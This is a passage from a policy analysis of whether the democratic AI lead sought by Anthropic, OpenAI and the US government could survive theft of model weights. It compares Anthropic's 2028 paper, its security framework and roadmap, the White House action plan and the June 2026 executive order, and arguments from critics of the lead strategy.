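The plans are weakest on how long it would take to build strong enough security. Aschenbrenner says "years", as do Hendrycks and colleagues, and the other two plans give no figure. *Security*, a talk by a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, describes a group of about 40 people trying to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years. Even if they succeed, a company with a 12-month lead would have to start building SL5 before it needed it.

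## What companies and governments that promise a lead say about theft

Companies and governments can do more about theft than independent writers can, but they also have more to lose by admitting that their protection is weak. Anthropic and the US government have both called theft a danger, but Anthropic left it out of its main argument for having a lead, and the government has not required companies to prevent it.

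### Amodei's entente

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described the best-known version of the strategy of keeping democracies ahead in AI, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, theRemaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

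Amodei doesn't say how long the lead must last. His list of what the coalition should keep from its adversaries includes chips and the machines that make them, but not model weights. Yet an adversary that stole the weights would get part of what the coalition was offering without accepting its terms.

He loosely compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. That programme shows both the appeal and the risk of sharing. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

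Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, again puts chips first. He calls refusing to sell chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China perhaps the most important single action. He thinks that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that the critical period for building powerful AI will very likely fall within those years. His next three defences are to equip democracies with AI, stop them from abusing it at home, and make its worst uses an international taboo, but none of the four involves protecting model weights.

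Amodei also warns that each generation of AI can help build the next, which could give whoever is ahead a runaway advantage. He wants to keep authoritarian countries from gaining that advantage first. But a country with enough chips could start the same process with a stolen model.

He also warns that a non-democratic government could seize a foreign company's data centre on its territory and use the AI running there. He considers this less dangerous than China's own AI programme, partly because owning a data centre doesn't enable a country to advance the frontier. Separately, he thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system. If so, a rival slightly behind the leader might use its own model to steal the leader's.

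### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made a more specific case in its *2028* paper, published on 14 May 2026. In the first of its two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a major new model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this time to set rules for AI, and the United States gains leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster and exporting it more cheaply.

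Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have stayed close in two ways. The first is access to chips, through smuggling and foreign data centres. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also train models on American chips in Southeast Asia, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The second is access to American models, which they distil and use as research tools.

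Anthropic recommends three policy actions:

- Tighten controls on chips, foreign data centres and chip-making equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
- Restrict access to American models and deter distillation, for example by making clear in law that it is illegal.
- Promote exports of American AI.

The main text does not discuss weight theft, insiders, or the security of AI laboratories. The closest passage is in the first scenario, where democracies use advanced AI to make their security systems, intellectual property and communications "more secure". This is a benefit of the lead, and Anthropic does not present it as necessary for keeping the lead.

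This omission is striking because Anthropic also writes that the Chinese government already hacks major corporations. It calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage", so it treats espionage as part of the paper's subject. It also says that a regime controlling a model with a new military capability could put that capability to use in "weeks, not years". By that reasoning, China could use a stolen model within weeks of the theft, which could eliminate much of its wait until 2029 or 2030.

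Anthropic could reply that China would still lack the chips to use a stolen model widely. It cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That advantage would help the leader rebuild its lead after a theft, but would do less to preserve time to set rules.

The effect on Anthropic's target can be put in rough numbers. Suppose that the three actions produce an 18-month lead, and that a theft would cut it to three months. If the chance of theft is p, then:

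average lead = 18 − 15p months

The average lead stays above Anthropic's 12-month minimum as long as p is below 40 percent. These figures are invented, and the average is misleading because democracies would have a lead of either 18 months or three. A government that began a year of negotiations believing it had 18 months could lose most of its bargaining power partway through.

### Security duties, one month later

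In June 2026, a month after the *2028* paper, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for laws on the most capable models. Here it describes model weights and training systems as high-value targets, "including for sophisticated state actors". The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to:

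- protect their weights, training systems and internal processes against both outsiders and insiders
- run regular practice attacks, including attempts to steal algorithmic secrets, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them
- report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it or having good reason to believe it had happened

Anthropic would also require good security from outside evaluators and partners with special access to models. This matters because outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April.

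The reporting rule covers stolen weights but not stolen methods, so OpenAI might not have had to report the 2023 breach of its staff forum. The rule also might not cover outsiders who use a restricted model without copying it. The 15 days begin only when the company discovers or has reason to suspect the theft, which could be weeks after the thief got in.

The proposal doesn't set a minimum level of security. Anthropic says that protection should match the consequences of a breach, which leaves companies and the agency to argue over whether that means SL3 or SL5. The proposal lists civil penalties for offences including failing to test models, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but weak security isn't on the list. A company with poor security might therefore avoid a penalty if it described that security accurately, though it could face one for lying about it.

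Anthropic justifies these duties by citing the risk of catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and does not connect them to the American lead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a short summary of the June proposals, warns in one sentence that "well-resourced state actors" may target weights, so lack of space does not explain the omission from the *2028* paper.

In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) comes closer to connecting theft with the lead. In the section on public safety, he calls for strong standards to protect weights and for companies to work with the government against major attackers. In the section on leadership by democracies, he proposes a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. That section doesn't mention theft, but he wants the coalition to adopt his earlier recommendations internationally, which include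 protecting weights.

He also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A gap that large would give a rival an overwhelming reason to steal, so the comparison supports his call for security as much as his call for a lead.

Anthropic's *Policy* web page, which sets out the company's priorities, returns to the narrower approach. To keep democracies ahead, it recommends chip controls, protection against distillation, and faster adoption of AI. It also summarises the June framework but leaves out the framework's security duties.

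### Anthropic's timetable for better security

Anthropic had expressed doubts about protection against states before it published the *2028* paper. On 5 May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, that it was sceptical about isolating its networks within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It also postponed the first phase of its research into extreme security from mid-May to the end of September, so that staff could work on a broad set of more ordinary improvements.

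Nine days later the company told policymakers that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible by 2028. The two statements are consistent, since isolation is only one defence and the company was still studying it, but both are relevant to whether the lead could last.

Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and run real work in it to measure how much productivity would fall. It had begun to introduce some of the controls into its normal systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on physical security. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the expected weights.

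Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but its deadline for most of the broad security improvements is 1 July 2027. If both dates are right, the company could have such a model for several months before it finishes strengthening the systems that protect the model. Anthropic expects to meet most of its safety goals by the time such AI arrives, but its examples do not include these improvements.

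Anthropic also says in the roadmap that it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. This caution is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a national strategy that needs the defence to work for one or two years.

### OpenAI and the US government

In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led coalition to keep democracies ahead in AI. His first recommendation was better security, including in data centres, to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. He did not say how well OpenAI protected its own weights or what the coalition should do after a theft.

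The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets "global dominance" in AI as its goal but gives no figure for how far ahead the US must be. One principle behind the whole plan is that America must prevent others from misusing or stealing its advanced technologies.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in the AGORA policy database, contains one action aimed directly at theft. Under it, defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence agencies should work with leading AI developers to protect the developers' innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The action has no deadline, budget or minimum standard.

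The plan is much stricter about data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies. These must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5, and agencies should write new technical standards for them. However, companies train their models in their own data centres before the government receives a copy, so a foreign spy could try to steal the same weights from a less secure data centre.

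The plan also tells agencies to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which could help the government notice a theft. If a Chinese project suddenly began to perform like an unreleased American model, American intelligence might find out before the model's developer did.

The plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, because foreign businesses and researchers might adopt them as standards. This doesn't conflict with guarding other models. The government leaves developers to decide which ones are too valuable to give away.

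President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it US policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. Developers of these models can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive them.

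That access comes with conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk. The order sets no similar conditions for the company that built the model and may have held it for months. It also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

The government acted more forcefully to control who could use the models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). DW reports that the administration feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

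Blocking foreign customers does not stop a spy from copying the weights and running them elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, asked the administration at the time to consider how the country could protect weights from theft by China.

There are reasonable arguments for a voluntary approach. Cooperation can start before a new law is passed, and badly designed rules could slow American companies without stopping spies. Agencies may also be helping companies in secret, though outsiders can't tell how much. However, a voluntary programme does least for the companies least interested in security.

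| | Anthropic's *2028* paper | Anthropic's June framework | US plan and 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead needed | 12 to 24 months | Not stated | "Dominance", with no figure |
| Theft by states | Not in the main text | Named, with proposed duties | Theft by adversaries named; cooperation is voluntary |
| Protection now | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| After a theft | Not stated | Report it within 15 days | Not stated |
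| Time and cost of closing the gap | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Should Anthropic have said it in the same paper?

Anthropic has disclosed its vulnerability to theft. It published its doubts about isolated networks in May, called for security duties in June, and admitted in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover capable states. Its critics can fairly complain only that it left this vulnerability out of the argument where it matters most.

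Congress can't manage a company's passwords, but it can require security programmes, pay for research into secure hardware and let agencies vet staff, just as it can fund export enforcement. This weakens the defence that a paper for policymakers should cover what policymakers control. Anthropic itself asked for security laws a month later. Its proposal that companies and the government share intelligence about distillation could also have covered attempted thefts.

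Secrecy is a better reason for leaving out details, because a company should not tell China which of its controls are weakest. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap partly for this reason. Every full-time employee can read the complete version, so the redactions hide more from outsiders than from an insider working for a foreign state. But Anthropic could have warned that theft might end the lead without revealing how to steal the weights. Altman had given that warning in a newspaper article two years earlier.

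Anthropic can also say that it made the disclosure in the roadmap, which a journalist or a legislator's assistant could find in minutes. This is a good answer to any charge of concealment, but a weaker one to the charge that the *2028* paper is incomplete. Someone who read only that paper could reasonably conclude that closing two channels would be enough to secure the lead.

A more cynical explanation is that chip controls and distillation laws mainly burden other companies, while security rules would burden Anthropic. The June framework counts against this, since Anthropic proposed rules that would apply to itself. Different teams may instead have written the documents for different purposes.

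The 12-to-24-month forecast depends on leaving out theft, though the case for chip controls does not. Anthropic could have corrected the forecast by adding protection against theft as a third condition and linking to its own roadmap.

### Critics of the lead itself

Some critics think the whole strategy is a mistake, however well companies guard their models. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American national security interests. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control AI that surpasses humans, so racing to build it is a suicide race that both sides lose, whoever finishes first. He would rather have countries build AI tools that people can control and set safety standards that keep companies from going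 further.

Amodei agrees that AI could escape human control but rejects the claim that this is inevitable or even probable. In his January essay, he writes that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that developers can reduce the danger by training models better, examining their inner workings and monitoring their behaviour. He is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, although he sees some chance of agreement on biological weapons. He fears that if the United States held back and China did not, an authoritarian government could gain dominant power.

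Tegmark and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a leader could make such AI safe in the time available, but both views support protecting the weights. If Tegmark is right, a longer lead is useful only if the leader refrains from building superintelligence, and a theft gives a second country the means to cause the same disaster. If Amodei is right, the leader could use the lead to do valuable safety work, and a theft would take away much of that time.

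Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage. But China may not trust an agreement with a country that is trying to increase its lead, and may put more effort into spying instead.

The magazine Current Affairs attacks the moral assumptions behind the entente. It calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects that he is helping to give the US military a dangerous technology. Amodei accepts part of this. He lists democracies second, after the Chinese government, among those who might use AI to seize power, and he wants to ban them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

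This criticism also bears on whether adversaries would accept the entente's offer. Amodei wants them to give up competing and accept a share of the benefits, but a government that expected the coalition to break its promises would have little reason to agree. Stealing the weights would give it a model that the coalition could not later switch off. Europeans saw that risk in June, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. According to DW, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it showed that Europe needed control over its own AI.
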